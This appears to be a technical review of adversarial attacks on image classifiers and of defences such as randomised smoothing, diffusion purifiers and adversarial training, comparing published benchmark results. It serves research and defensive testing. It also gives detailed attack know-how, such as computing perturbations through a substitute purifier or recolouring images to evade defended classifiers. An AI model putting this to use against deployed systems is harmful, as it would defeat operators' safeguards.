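$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.99$ and $p_2 = 0.01$, the radius is about 1.16.

The guarantee holds for any perturbation within the radius, whichever source network produced it and even if the attacker has the weights. It doesn't cover larger perturbations. Changing every value in a 224-by-224-pixel colour image by a single brightness step gives a perturbation of length 1.52, which is already outside the radius. At 4/255 the length can reach 6.1, and at 16/255 it can reach 24.3. A smoothed classifier may still resist such attacks, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

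The certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so a wrong answer on the clean image can be certified too. The defender estimates the shares from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small probability of being wrong, which the defender chooses in advance.

### The 2023 SIA test

Wang, Zhang and Zhang tested most of these defences together in *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability* (September 2023). Their attack, SIA, divides the image into a three-by-three grid of blocks and applies a random change to each, such as a flip, shift, rescaling or added noise. The parts of the object stay roughly in place. At each of ten momentum steps, the attack averages the gradients of 20 images changed in this way.

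The attack used eight standard networks, including transformers, together as the source, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. It succeeded on 78.2% of images against randomised smoothing and on at least 89.9% against each of eight other defences: JPEG, feature distillation (a version of JPEG designed for neural networks), bit-depth reduction, random resizing and padding, HGD, NRP, the third-placed entry in the 2017 competition, and an ensemble-trained Inception-v3. In the results, "FD" means feature distillation, not feature denoising.

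SIA required no information about any purifier. Its perturbations had to survive flips, shifts, noise and resizing during the attack, so it isn't surprising that they also survived compression and padding. The test doesn't include a diffusion purifier, and its newest defence, NRP, dates from 2020.

The result for randomised smoothing is consistent with the certificate. A perturbation at 16/255 can be many times longer than a typical certified radius, so the guarantee covers little at this budget. The result may also include errors on clean images, because smoothing lowers clean accuracy. If the smoothed classifier already got 30% of the images wrong, the attack fooled it on about 69% of the rest, which would still be a poor result for a defence with a guarantee.

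### Attacking through another purifier

A budget of 4/255 is a better test of whether purifiers share weaknesses. For this part of their July 2026 study, Wang, Zheng and colleagues placed each of eight purifiers in front of the same standard ResNet-50. They computed the attack through a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion model called DDIM. It adds as much noise as the DiffPure setting above but removes it in three large steps, so computing its gradient takes little memory.

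The attack is ordinary PGD with 40 steps. Since DDIM is random, each step averages the gradient over five runs. Attacking one image takes 2.3 minutes.

The table gives the share of wrong answers on 500 images. "PGD, classifier only" ignores the purifier, while "PGD through DDIM" allows for one.

| Purifier | Method | No attack | PGD, classifier only | PGD through DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | Averages each 5×5 neighbourhood | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
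| Gaussian | Adds faint noise, then blurs | 11.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | Compresses at 20% quality | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | Noises, then denoises | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | Starts from pure noise, guided by the input | 7.6% | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | Adds contrastive guidance to the denoising | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | Combines different kinds of noise | 4.4% | 6.0% | 69.6% |
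| SSNI | Adjusts the noise to each image | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% |
| Average | | 7.3% | 16.5% | 79.5% |

The study's headline average attack success rate is 80.4%, which includes the 87.6% rate against the ResNet-50 with no purifier. The average for the eight purifiers alone is 79.5%. The study's rules require images that every system classifies correctly before the attack, but the "No attack" column shows that the purifiers caused some errors by themselves. Correcting for these errors lowers the purifier average to about 78%, which hardly affects the conclusion. The correction matters more for the attack that ignores the purifier, whose success rate against DiffPure falls from 6.0% to about 1%.

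Under the simpler attack, SSNI looked almost as safe as DiffPure, but it failed on 91.2% of images once the attacker allowed for a purifier. It also caused the fewest errors on clean images, perhaps because it changes images less, which would also leave more of a well-made perturbation in place.

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the untargeted attack through DDIM succeeded on every image against all eight purifiers. Image damage doesn't explain these results, because a targeted version at the same budget produced the chosen label on 62.0% to 96.6% of images, depending on the purifier.

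The attack transferred much less well when Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed it through the mean filter instead of DDIM. It still succeeded on all images against the mean filter itself, but on only 7.4% against DiffPure and 13.2% against SSNI. An attack that survives heavy purification tends to survive light purification too, but the reverse doesn't hold.

To look for the cause in the purifiers themselves, they also added random noise to clean images and mapped where each purifier's output still responded to it. The maps overlapped for every pair of purifiers. In many places, the output consistently shifted in one direction whatever the noise, which suggests that purifiers more often smooth a perturbation into something else than restore the original pixels.

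### The shared classifier

The attacker had the exact ResNet-50 behind each target purifier, so the 79.5% measures transfer between purifiers, not between unknown systems.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues defend this design by arguing that if a shared classifier made transfer inevitable, attacks through the mean filter would have beaten DiffPure too, and they did not. This shows that the choice of purifier matters, but not that the attack would work with a different classifier. At this budget, as described earlier, their plain PGD examples from ResNet-50 rarely fooled other standard networks. An attack through DDIM might transfer better, because perturbations that survive purification may depend less on details of one network. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with a ConvNeXt or a transformer behind the target purifiers.

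The diffusion purifiers may also share a pretrained diffusion model. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, note that most later methods change DiffPure's denoising process but keep the same pretrained model. If DDIM used that model too, the attacker had part of the target purifier. A shared model can't fully explain the attack's success, though, because the attack did even better against the mean filter, the Gaussian purifier and JPEG, which contain no diffusion model.

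The shared classifier gives the attacker an advantage, but not an unrealistic one. Many operators use a public classifier, and one who added a purifier and relied on keeping it secret would be in much the same position as the targets here.

### Disputed results for diffusion purifiers

Much of the disagreement about diffusion purifiers concerns the attacker's gradient. *DiffAttack* (2023) argues that earlier automatic attacks failed against these purifiers because gradients vanished or exploded over the long chain of denoising steps, the computation ran out of memory, and the purifier's randomness changed the result from run to run. These problems hinder the attacker but do not make the system robust.

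A popular shortcut called BPDA runs the image through the purifier but computes the gradient as if the purifier had changed nothing. In the comparison by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, its success rate was 77.6% against the mean filter but only 15.8% against DiffPure, which alters even clean images too much for that assumption to hold. The table compares BPDA with attacks that compute a gradient through DDIM.

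| Attack | DiffPure | Average of eight purifiers |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 15.8% | 47.6% |
| DiffHammer | 47.2% | 64.3% |
| DiffPGD | 49.0% | 65.6% |
| DiffBreak | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| DiffAttack | 60.0% | 76.2% |
| PGD, five runs averaged | 63.6% | 79.5% |

The order of the last five rows is less certain than the gap between them and BPDA. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reran the competing attacks under their own transfer rules, and DiffBreak limits how visible the change is rather than how much each pixel changes. DiffPGD uses a single random run per step, so much of its shortfall probably comes from a noisier gradient.

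Supporters of diffusion purification have mostly responded by building better purifiers. *Purify++* (2023) uses newer diffusion models, controls the randomness more carefully, and reports the best results for a diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10, but those results don't show how well it would work on ImageNet. Other designs use the input image to guide the denoising, but *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) notes that these guided methods lack even a basic evaluation and have no agreed settings.

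In the 2026 test, one of the four newer diffusion purifiers, ContrastDiff, beat DiffPure by 28 images out of 500, and the other three did worse than DiffPure. Their designers may have tuned them for other attacks or settings, but the test provides no evidence that two or three years of refinement fixed this weakness.

Chen and Lu question whether a purifier needs a diffusion model. Their purifier, MAEP, trains on attacked images with half of the patches hidden and learns to rebuild the clean image. They placed MAEP and other purifiers in front of a ResNet-50 and compared them using attacks designed without taking the purifier into account.

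| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 0% |
| MAEP | 78.0% | 73.9% |
| MAEP trained only on CIFAR-10 | 77.8% | 70.6% |
| DISCO (no diffusion) | 77.5% | 70.4% |
| DiffPure | 70.0% | 67.1% |
| DDA (diffusion) | 77.9% | 1.4% |

DDA uses a diffusion model to repair everyday image damage such as blur, and its failure shows that such a model doesn't automatically protect a classifier. Chen and Lu conclude that diffusion purifiers reduce clean accuracy by about ten points, while MAEP reduces it by only three. But they took DiffPure's figures from other work, and if that work used the older ResNet-50 weights, which reach about 76%, DiffPure's real loss would be nearer six points. Chen and Lu also find that diffusion purifiers work poorly against changes of colour, which the next section covers.

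Chen and Lu's table can't show which purifier is safest against an attacker who expects a purifier. Based on the image-quality scores they report, MAEP changes a clean image by roughly 5 brightness steps (root mean square) and DiffPure by about 14. Because MAEP changes images so little, it may be easy to attack with BPDA, as the mean filter was, but confirming this would require running the attack.

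Anyone testing a purifier should therefore run the minimum set of attacks on classifiers alone, then add PGD through a public diffusion purifier with a few denoising steps, averaging at least five runs at each PGD step. The PGD attack is worth running twice, once with the target's own classifier behind the source purifier and once with a different one. If the success rate falls sharply with the different classifier, most of the protection comes from keeping the classifier secret, and the operator will lose that protection if an attacker guesses which public model is in use.

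## Attacks that recolour, rebuild or patch the image

The feature-denoising ResNet-152 resists most pixel perturbations computed on standard networks, but it is much more vulnerable to changes of colour. In *Natural Color Fool*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recoloured photographs to fool a standard Inception-v3, then tested them on the ResNet-152. It misclassified 58.2% of the recoloured photographs, compared with 24.4% of the originals.

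### Changes outside the budget

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes an unrestricted attack as one that makes large, visible changes that fool the classifier but don't change what a person recognises in the image. These attacks have no pixel budget.

Adversarial training lowers the loss only for changes within a set limit. Repainting a red car blue can change some pixel values by more than 100 brightness steps, which is more than 25 times the limit for a network trained at 4/255. The network may still recognise the car, but its training gives little reason to expect that. The change is also far too large for a randomised smoothing certificate to cover.

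Purifiers may instead fail because they remove patterns that look unlike a real photograph, and a photograph of a car recoloured blue still looks real.

In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) generated images that fooled classifiers robust to small perturbations. Adversarial training against the attack didn't stop it. But they tuned the attack to each target classifier, so their results don't show how well such images transfer.

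### Recolouring

Natural Color Fool (NCF) first divides the picture into regions, such as a car and the mountain behind it. A library built from real photographs gives 20 typical colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of region. The attack picks one at random for each region, combines them into a target palette, and maps the picture's colours towards it:

$$x' = T(x - \mu) + \mu_H$$

Here $x$ is one pixel's colour as three numbers, $\mu$ is the picture's average colour, $\mu_H$ is the palette's average colour, and $T$ is a 3×3 matrix. The same map applies to every pixel, so outlines don't move.

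NCF tries 50 random palettes on the source network and keeps the most damaging one. It then takes 15 momentum steps that change each entry of $T$ by at most 0.2. It repeats the whole search ten times and uses the best result. The gradient steps adjust only the nine entries of $T$, while a pixel attack adjusts every pixel value, so NCF has much less room to overfit to the source network.

The table shows error rates on the 1,000 competition images, with Inception-v3 as the source. The last column corrects, as before, for images that the target misclassifies without an attack.

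| Target | No attack | NCF | NCF, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, undefended | 11.4% | 57.7% | 52% |
| VGG-19 with JPEG | 17.4% | 62.6% | 55% |
| VGG-19 with NRP | 16.8% | 66.2% | 59% |
| VGG-19 with ComDefend (learned compression) | 28.2% | 73.5% | 63% |
| VGG-19 with greyscale conversion | 26.7% | 37.9% | 15% |
| ResNet-50, undefended | 7.5% | 47.7% | 43% |
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 29.2% | 61.2% | 45% |
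| ResNet-152 with feature denoising | 24.4% | 58.2% | 45% |
| ResNeXt-101, denoising throughout | 19.8% | 60.1% | 50% |
| HGD | 2.0% | 23.5% | 22% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2.4% | 26.0% | 24% |
| Ensemble-trained Inception-v3 | 7.7% | 32.6% | 27% |
| Ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 4.2% | 26.9% | 24% |

Against NCF, the adversarially trained networks did no better than an undefended ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-152 would be a fairer comparison, but the contrast with pixel attacks is large. Even with four source networks and a budget of 16/255, the RAP attacks described earlier fooled the feature-denoising network on only 26% to 28% of the images it otherwise classified correctly, calculated with the same clean error rate of 24.4%.

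Yuan and colleagues suggest that feature denoising fails because recolouring adds little high-frequency noise for the blocks to remove. This can't be the whole explanation, because the adversarial training that protects both ResNet-152s from pixel attacks didn't help either. Yuan and colleagues label the two models only "B" and "D", but they are almost certainly the published pair without and with denoising blocks, and NCF fooled both equally often.

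NRP and ComDefend made VGG-19 easier to fool. In a sample image of an egret, the purifiers left the false colours in place and damaged the feathers or added irrelevant patterns. Greyscale conversion worked much better because it removes most of what NCF changes, but it more than doubled the errors on clean images. An attacker who expected greyscale conversion could change brightness instead. HGD and random resizing look strong partly because they protect different, more accurate classifiers, so the table doesn't show how much the defences themselves contribute.

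Some of NCF's success may have little to do with the source network. When the attack only chose the best of 50 random palettes, without gradient steps or repeats, ResNet-50 still misclassified 33.0% of images. Standard networks may be bad at recognising objects in unusual colours. A tester can measure this effect by also trying random palettes chosen without a source network.

The recoloured images scored nearly as well as the originals on NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate a picture. The technical score fell from 5.033 to 4.939 and the aesthetic score from 4.457 to 4.360.

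### Rebuilding the image with a diffusion model

*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates images from text. Its attack is called DiffAttack, but it is different from the DiffAttack in the previous section, which targets diffusion purifiers.

DiffAttack runs the model's denoising process backwards to turn a photograph into a partly noisy internal code. It then adjusts that code over 30 iterations and lets the model rebuild the picture. The adjustment has three aims:

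- It raises the source network's loss.
- It spreads out the diffusion model's attention, so that the category's name no longer matches one part of the picture. The hope is that a change which confuses this model will also confuse other classifiers.
- It keeps the model's record of which parts of the picture resemble one another close to the original, which preserves the layout.

The number of backward steps limits how much the picture can change. DiffAttack uses five of the model's 20 steps because ten caused visible distortion.

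The next table gives the accuracy of defended targets under attack with Inception-v3 as the source, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. PI-FGSM is a pixel attack that spreads its changes over small areas. PerC-AL's changes are so faint that they barely transfer, so its column roughly indicates clean accuracy. FID measures how much a set of images differs as a group from real photographs, and the unattacked images score 57.8.

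| Target | PerC-AL | Momentum | PI-FGSM | NCF | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 95.6% | 77.9% | 73.4% | 71.1% | 62.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 94.4% | 76.8% | 68.6% | 66.4% | 65.5% |
| Third-placed 2017 entry | 96.7% | 65.2% | 57.2% | 74.6% | 70.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 74.2% | 62.7% | 37.1% | 29.0% | 52.8% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | 80.8% | 51.1% | 42.3% | 48.8% | 46.0% |
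| Ensemble-trained Inception-v3, 3 networks | 76.7% | 49.8% | 45.0% | 47.2% | 43.8% |
| Ensemble-trained Inception-v3, 4 networks | 75.4% | 53.7% | 44.6% | 49.0% | 43.1% |
| Ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 88.6% | 70.5% | 62.0% | 60.5% | 58.3% |
| Average | 85.3% | 63.5% | 53.8% | 55.8% | 55.2% |
| FID | 58.4 | 80.5 | 92.5 | 66.7 | 62.3 |

DiffAttack was the strongest attack against five of the eight defences, but PI-FGSM did slightly better on average. DiffAttack has a clearer advantage in image quality, as its FID is only 4.5 above that of the clean images.

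NCF looks much stronger here than in its own paper, with the ensemble-trained Inception-v3 misclassifying 52.8% of images rather than 32.6%. The most likely reason is that Chen, Chen and colleagues resized every image to 224 pixels, while Inception networks normally expect 299. The PerC-AL column suggests that this model already misclassified about 23% of the resized images, three times the rate in the NCF paper.

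The paper also claims that DiffAttack withstands purifiers better than the other attacks, because purification restored less accuracy after it. That comparison favours attacks that leave more images correctly classified before purification. With a purifier in front of the source network, accuracy was higher under DiffAttack than under PI-FGSM, at 27.8% against 21.5% with DiffPure and 16.2% against 7.7% with NRP.

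### Rebuilt images and shape bias

Another diffusion attack, ACA, provides the best transfer evidence on shape-biased and debiased networks. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) introduce it in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*. ACA converts the photograph fully back to noise, guided by an automatic caption, then changes that noise in ten momentum steps and rebuilds the picture. It can therefore alter shape, texture and colour together.

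Their defence table includes a debiased ResNet-50, trained on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, and a "Shape-ResNet" trained on stylised images. The error rates below are for all the attacks, computed on the transformer ViT-B, with an ordinary ResNet-50 for comparison.

| Attack | What it changes | Standard | Shape-ResNet | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 7.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
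| Rebuilding only | Reconstruction errors | 8.0% | 8.1% | 5.1% |
| SAE | Hue and saturation | 49.7% | 49.6% | 35.1% |
| ADef | Small deformations | 9.9% | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| ReColorAdv | Colour | 17.5% | 18.4% | 11.6% |
| cAdv | Colour, with a colourising network | 26.1% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| tAdv | Texture | 25.8% | 25.4% | 16.4% |
| ACE | Colour filter | 22.0% | 21.0% | 11.6% |
| ColorFool | Colour, by region | 35.7% | 35.0% | 20.3% |
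| NCF | Colour palette | 50.6% | 47.5% | 34.4% |
| ACA | Shape, texture and colour | 60.2% | 60.8% | 55.6% |

The Shape-ResNet did almost exactly as well as the standard network, even against the texture attack. It is probably the version that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylised and ordinary images and then on ordinary images alone. It can't be the version trained only on stylised images, which would have made far more errors on clean images. Finishing the training on ordinary images may have undone much of what the Shape-ResNet learned from the stylised ones.

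Debiased training helped more than Chen, Li and colleagues suggest when they call these defences not particularly effective. It cut the error rate by 29% to 47% against the colour and texture attacks. Part of the gain may come from a better classifier or better-suited preprocessing, since the debiased network also made fewer errors on clean images. But it also made fewer errors than an undefended ResNet-152, which misclassified 42.3% of NCF's images. The advantage nearly disappeared against ACA, whose changes go beyond colour and texture.

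ACA also succeeded against the other defences:

| Defence | No attack | ACA |
|---|---|---|
| HGD | 1.2% | 52.2% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1.8% | 53.6% |
| Third-placed 2017 entry | 3.2% | 53.9% |
| JPEG | 6.2% | 59.7% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 17.6% | 63.4% |
| DiffPure | 15.4% | 63.7% |
| Ensemble-trained Inception-v3, 3 networks | 6.8% | 59.8% |
| Ensemble-trained Inception-v3, 4 networks | 8.9% | 62.2% |
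| Ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 2.6% | 53.6% |

ACA's average success rate was 58.1% over all eleven defended targets, almost the same as its 58.7% on undefended networks. After correcting for clean errors, ACA fooled the ensemble-trained Inception-v3 on 57% of images both with and without DiffPure, so DiffPure made no difference. Consistent with this, Chen and Lu (2025) found that diffusion purifiers work poorly against colour changes. The ACA paper suggests that DiffPure and bit-depth reduction make ACA's images more effective, but the corrected result doesn't support this for DiffPure.

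### Textured patches

*PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) pastes small squares of texture onto an image and leaves most of it unchanged. The textures come from a dictionary of 30 for each ImageNet category, built using the features of VGG-19. A small network learns where to place each patch and which piece of texture to use, based on the confidence scores the target returns for each attempt.

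PatchAttack is therefore a query-based attack. Its results show whether a defence removes the weakness to patches, but they do not measure transfer. The table gives results on 1,000 validation images.

| Measure | Standard ResNet-50 | SIN-trained network | Feature-denoising ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 72.8% | 73.7% | 61.6% |
| Accuracy, untargeted, up to four 4% patches | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
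| Average queries for that attack | 1,137 | 1,242 | 919 |
| Targeted success, up to ten 2% patches | 97.6% | 96.3% | 84.0% |
| Targeted success, up to ten 4% patches | 99.7% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Average area covered by that attack | 10.0% | 10.3% | 13.4% |
| Average queries for that attack | 8,643 | 9,229 | 13,932 |
| Targeted success, up to ten 10% patches | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

Feature denoising made targeted attacks somewhat harder, but the network that used it was unusually vulnerable to plain coloured rectangles. These reduced its accuracy to zero while covering only 0.48% of the image, or about 240 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. On the standard ResNet-50, they had to cover 5.4% to have the same effect.

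Yang and colleagues expected a shape-biased network to be the best defence against texture patches, but they saw no added robustness from shape bias. The network they tested has a clean accuracy of 73.7% in the paper's table and 77.7% in its text, and both figures are again too high for a network trained only on SIN. The strongly shape-biased network has therefore not been tested against either ACA or PatchAttack.

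An appendix measures transfer, using patches made with an earlier white-box method. Patches computed on VGG-19 and covering 9% of the image cut that network's accuracy to 0.2%. Four other standard networks kept accuracies of 56.0% to 65.3%, about 10 to 16 points below their clean accuracy. Some of that loss may come from the patch covering part of the object. Targeted patches succeeded on 98.2% of images against VGG-19 and on at most 1.7% against the others. None of the four other networks had a defence, so the experiment shows weak transfer between ordinary networks but does not test transfer to defended ones.

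### Comparing attacks without a pixel budget

Recolouring, rebuilding and patching have no common unit of size, and the image-quality scores above don't provide one. NIMA measures how good a picture looks and FID compares groups of images, so neither measures whether a particular picture still shows the original object. ACA's images scored higher on NIMA than the clean photographs, 5.54 against 5.15, but an attractive picture of the wrong animal could also score higher.

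ACA sometimes changes the object. Chen, Li and colleagues show examples and suggest that poor captions may be the cause. *AdvDiffuser* (2023) warns that changing a generator's internal code can visibly distort the original concept. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) argues that an attack loses its purpose if the image's meaning changes.

Recolouring can also make a label wrong without changing the object's shape. An indigo bunting recoloured yellow is still recognisable as a bird, but not as an indigo bunting. NCF's library covers 150 broad kinds of region, while ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a colour that is natural for the region may be wrong for the species.

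The soundest way to check an adversarial image's label is to ask people. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) had human annotators label its images, and its transfer test on handwritten digits used only images whose labels they confirmed. These fooled the adversarially trained source network every time, but the other classifiers labelled 63.0% to 84.9% of them correctly.

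The earlier correction for clean errors also works here if the share of images whose original label people reject replaces the clean error rate. It then gives the network's lowest possible error rate on the remaining images. If a fifth of ACA's images had lost their object and the Shape-ResNet had misclassified all of those, it would still have misclassified 51% of the rest. ACA's high success rates therefore probably don't come only from images that lost their object, but lower success rates could.

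Testing two defences on the same attacked images avoids part of the problem, because the comparison then needs no common budget. However, ruined images raise both error rates and can hide a real difference between the defences. A sensible way to compare attacks is to report their success rate on images that people still label correctly, along with a measure of visible change.

The adversarially trained targets in these experiments are also old, and include none of the robust ConvNeXts and Swins that did best against pixel attacks. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* argues that small perturbations increasingly fail as defences improve, especially when they have to transfer, which gives attackers a reason to use larger changes. The closest evidence on newer robust networks comes from the attack by Kouni and colleagues described earlier, but it adds wave patterns instead of natural changes.

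Testing a newer network this way takes modest compute. Chen, Li and colleagues measured about 10 seconds per image for NCF and 125 for ACA on one A100 GPU, or roughly 3 and 35 hours for 1,000 images. A tester with little time could start with NCF and random palettes, then run ACA on a smaller sample and have people label the results.

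## Comparing the defence families on common tests

HGD, the denoiser that won the 2017 competition, is one of the weakest defences in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, where transferred examples fooled it on 84.5% of images. It looks like one of the strongest in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, where the figure was 5.9%. Both benchmarks generated the examples on a standard ResNet-50, using a plain iterated attack with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

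### Why results from different papers cannot be ranked together

Much of that gap probably comes from the source network. The attack also did about twice as well on an undefended VGG in the first benchmark (72.7% on VGG-19) as in the second (36.5% on VGG-16). Wang, Ge and colleagues point out that the software library torchvision has released new ResNet weights, trained with stronger data augmentation, that make the networks more robust. Two papers can therefore both name ResNet-50 as the source but use different weights.

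The defended targets vary too. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tests its attack on four adversarially trained Inception networks, HGD, NRP, JPEG and bit-depth reduction. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses adversarial training, HGD, randomised smoothing, NRP and DiffPure. Averages over the two sets can't be compared. Even a shared label can be misleading, because *Latent Transfer Attack* also uses "AT" for the weaker, ensemble-trained networks.

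Comparisons inside a single paper can also be unfair. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, an attack that averages gradients over 20 noisy copies of the image beat an attack that uses one randomly resized copy, 68.6% to 65.4%. When the resizing attack also used 20 copies, it reached 76.5%. A defence tested only against the newest attack may therefore not have been tested against the strongest one.

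To compare families, a defender needs studies that ran several of them under one protocol. The two benchmarks above are the broadest.

### Twenty-three attacks on eleven defences

Zhao and colleagues sort their 23 attacks into five categories:

- Gradient stabilisation uses momentum and similar methods.
- Input augmentation computes gradients on resized, shifted or otherwise altered copies.
- Feature disruption attacks the source's internal features.
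- Surrogate refinement changes the source network, for instance by training it adversarially.
- Generative modelling trains a network to produce the perturbations.

The latest version of the study covers 11 defences in four groups. Three process the input, three are purification networks (HGD, NRP and DiffPure), and three are adversarially trained classifiers, one of which uses feature denoising. The fourth group contains two practical systems, Google's commercial image-labelling service and PubDef. PubDef is a classifier trained specifically against transferred attacks, using adversarial examples computed on 24 public networks.

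The table combines the benchmark's results with the drawbacks of each defence. All the attacks have a budget of 16/255. PGD runs on a standard ResNet-50, CDA is a generative attack, and RFA uses an adversarially trained source. The success rates are corrected for clean errors, as in earlier sections. Empty cells mark defences that the benchmark doesn't include.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Added training | Added work per image | PGD | CDA | RFA |
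|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DenseNet-121) | 100% | none | none | 80% | 99% | 78% |
| None (ViT-B) | 94.7% | none | none | 17% | 81% | 72% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 89.1% | none | negligible | 100% | 97% | 79% |
| Random resizing and padding | 94.1% | none | negligible | 98% | 98% | 76% |
| HGD | 98.0% | a denoiser | one denoiser pass | 84% | 100% | 72% |
| NRP | 90.2% | about 110 GPU-hours | one purifier pass | 77% | 0% | 12% |
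| DiffPure | 91.7% | none with a public diffusion model | about 150 denoising steps | 5% | 59% | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 77.8% | about 6,700 GPU-hours in total | none | 0% | 5% | 51% |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | 81.4% | slightly more than the row above | the denoising blocks | 0% | 5% | 43% |
| PubDef | 95.4% | attacks on 24 networks | none | 46% | 98% | 61% |
| Randomised smoothing | | training on noisy images | one pass per noisy copy | | | |
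| Stylised training | | repainting the training images | none | | | |
| Debiased training | | style transfer during training | none | | | |

The overhead listed for each method comes from its own description rather than a common measurement. The clean accuracies are higher than a defender would see in use, because the test contains only images that four standard convolutional networks classify correctly. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 that scores 78% here gets about 62% on the full ImageNet validation set.

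Adversarial training largely withstood every attack except RFA. The plain adversarially trained network misclassified 22.2% of the images without any attack, at most 26.0% under the other 22 attacks, and 62.0% under RFA. This supports the earlier advice to attack a robust target from a robust source. A source trained with only a tiny budget did not have this effect, although it fooled DenseNet-121 on 99.1% of images.

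Feature denoising helped more against RFA than in the tests described earlier. The network with denoising blocks kept 46.6% accuracy and the one without them kept 38.0%. This gap of 8.6 points compares with 3.6 points on clean images. If these are the two ResNet-152s that Xie and colleagues published, the blocks may help most against attacks suited to robust targets. But this is one attack on one pair of networks, and the source was a ResNet-50, not a closely matched ResNet-152.

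The input-processing defences faced a harder test than their results suggest. PGD fooled the classifier protected by bit-depth reduction on every image, but fooled the undefended DenseNet-121 on only 80%. That protected classifier was almost certainly the ResNet-50 used to generate the adversarial examples, so the attacker had access to everything except the processing step. The same is probably true of the other input-processing defences and perhaps of NRP. DiffPure had an advantage because it protected a different network, a WideResNet-50.

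The table leaves out a third adversarially trained network, a ResNet-50 trained against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 3, because its figures are hard to believe. Its clean accuracy is 77.0%, but plain PGD supposedly fooled it on 61.2% of images, and most stronger attacks on only slightly more. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the different type of training budget. A fault in the attack runs, such as wrong image normalisation, could also explain why such a weak attack does so well and the others add so little.

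### What each purifier removes

PGD fooled NRP far more often than it fooled DiffPure, while CDA fooled DiffPure more often. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to what each purifier learned to remove. NRP's training perturbations tend to form broad patterns like those of a generative attack such as CDA. DiffPure learned to remove fine random noise, so it removes PGD's fine patterns but leaves broad ones. They conclude that defences overfit to the perturbations used to build them.

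The explanation fits DiffPure better than NRP. CDA's uncorrected success rate against NRP was 3.9%, but NRP made errors on 9.8% of clean images, so the attack apparently improved NRP's accuracy. A purifier trained on attacked images might clean them better than it preserves ordinary ones, but it seems at least as likely that the two figures were measured differently.

RFA's 67% against DiffPure also shows that an attack can transfer between families of defences, whereas Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested transfer only within each family. The attack was computed on an adversarially trained classifier, without using the purifier. An operator who combines the two families therefore can't assume that they fail independently.

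CDA is easier to notice than RFA. Ten graduate students who compared 3,000 pairs of attacked images judged the generative attacks to have the worst visual quality. Classifiers also labelled almost all of CDA's images "harp", which an operator could spot in the logs. RFA preserved the images' structure better than PGD on the study's automatic measure, but it shifted their colours more.

PubDef did poorly for a defence built to stop transferred attacks, but it was designed for a perturbation budget of 4/255. The benchmark tested only undefended networks at 8/255, so it can't show which defence family does best at small budgets.

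The figures for Google's service are less precise. Each attack used 100 images and changed the service's top label on 55% to 94% of them. A change from "dog" to "terrier" would count as a success, so random noise of the same size would be a useful control.

### The 2026 benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues cover more than 100 attacks but only five defences: one adversarially trained network, HGD, randomised smoothing, NRP and DiffPure. They leave out feature denoising, PubDef and simple input processing.

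The attacks fall into six categories: those that change the gradient step, the input, the loss or the source network, those that train a generator, and those that attack several networks together. The table gives uncorrected success rates for plain I-FGSM and for the attack with the best overall average in each category.

| Attack | What it changes | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
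|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Baseline | 39.7% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MEF | Gradient step | 47.6% | 41.2% | 86.7% | 81.6% | 44.3% |
| OPS | Input | 60.9% | 69.4% | 98.1% | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| BFA | Loss | 44.6% | 33.0% | 78.0% | 79.7% | 26.0% |
| LTP | Trains a generator | 41.1% | 29.4% | 97.3% | 69.8% | 26.0% |
| DRA | Source network | 70.8% | 85.7% | 93.2% | 86.4% | 75.3% |
| MBA | Several networks | 48.6% | 36.7% | 90.8% | 82.3% | 24.8% |

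The benchmark doesn't report clean accuracies for the defended targets, but the success rates of its weakest attacks give upper limits on their clean error rates. One generative attack succeeded on only 38.4% of images against the adversarially trained network, so the network's clean error rate should be no higher than that. The same reasoning gives upper limits of 26.2% for randomised smoothing and 8.7% for DiffPure.

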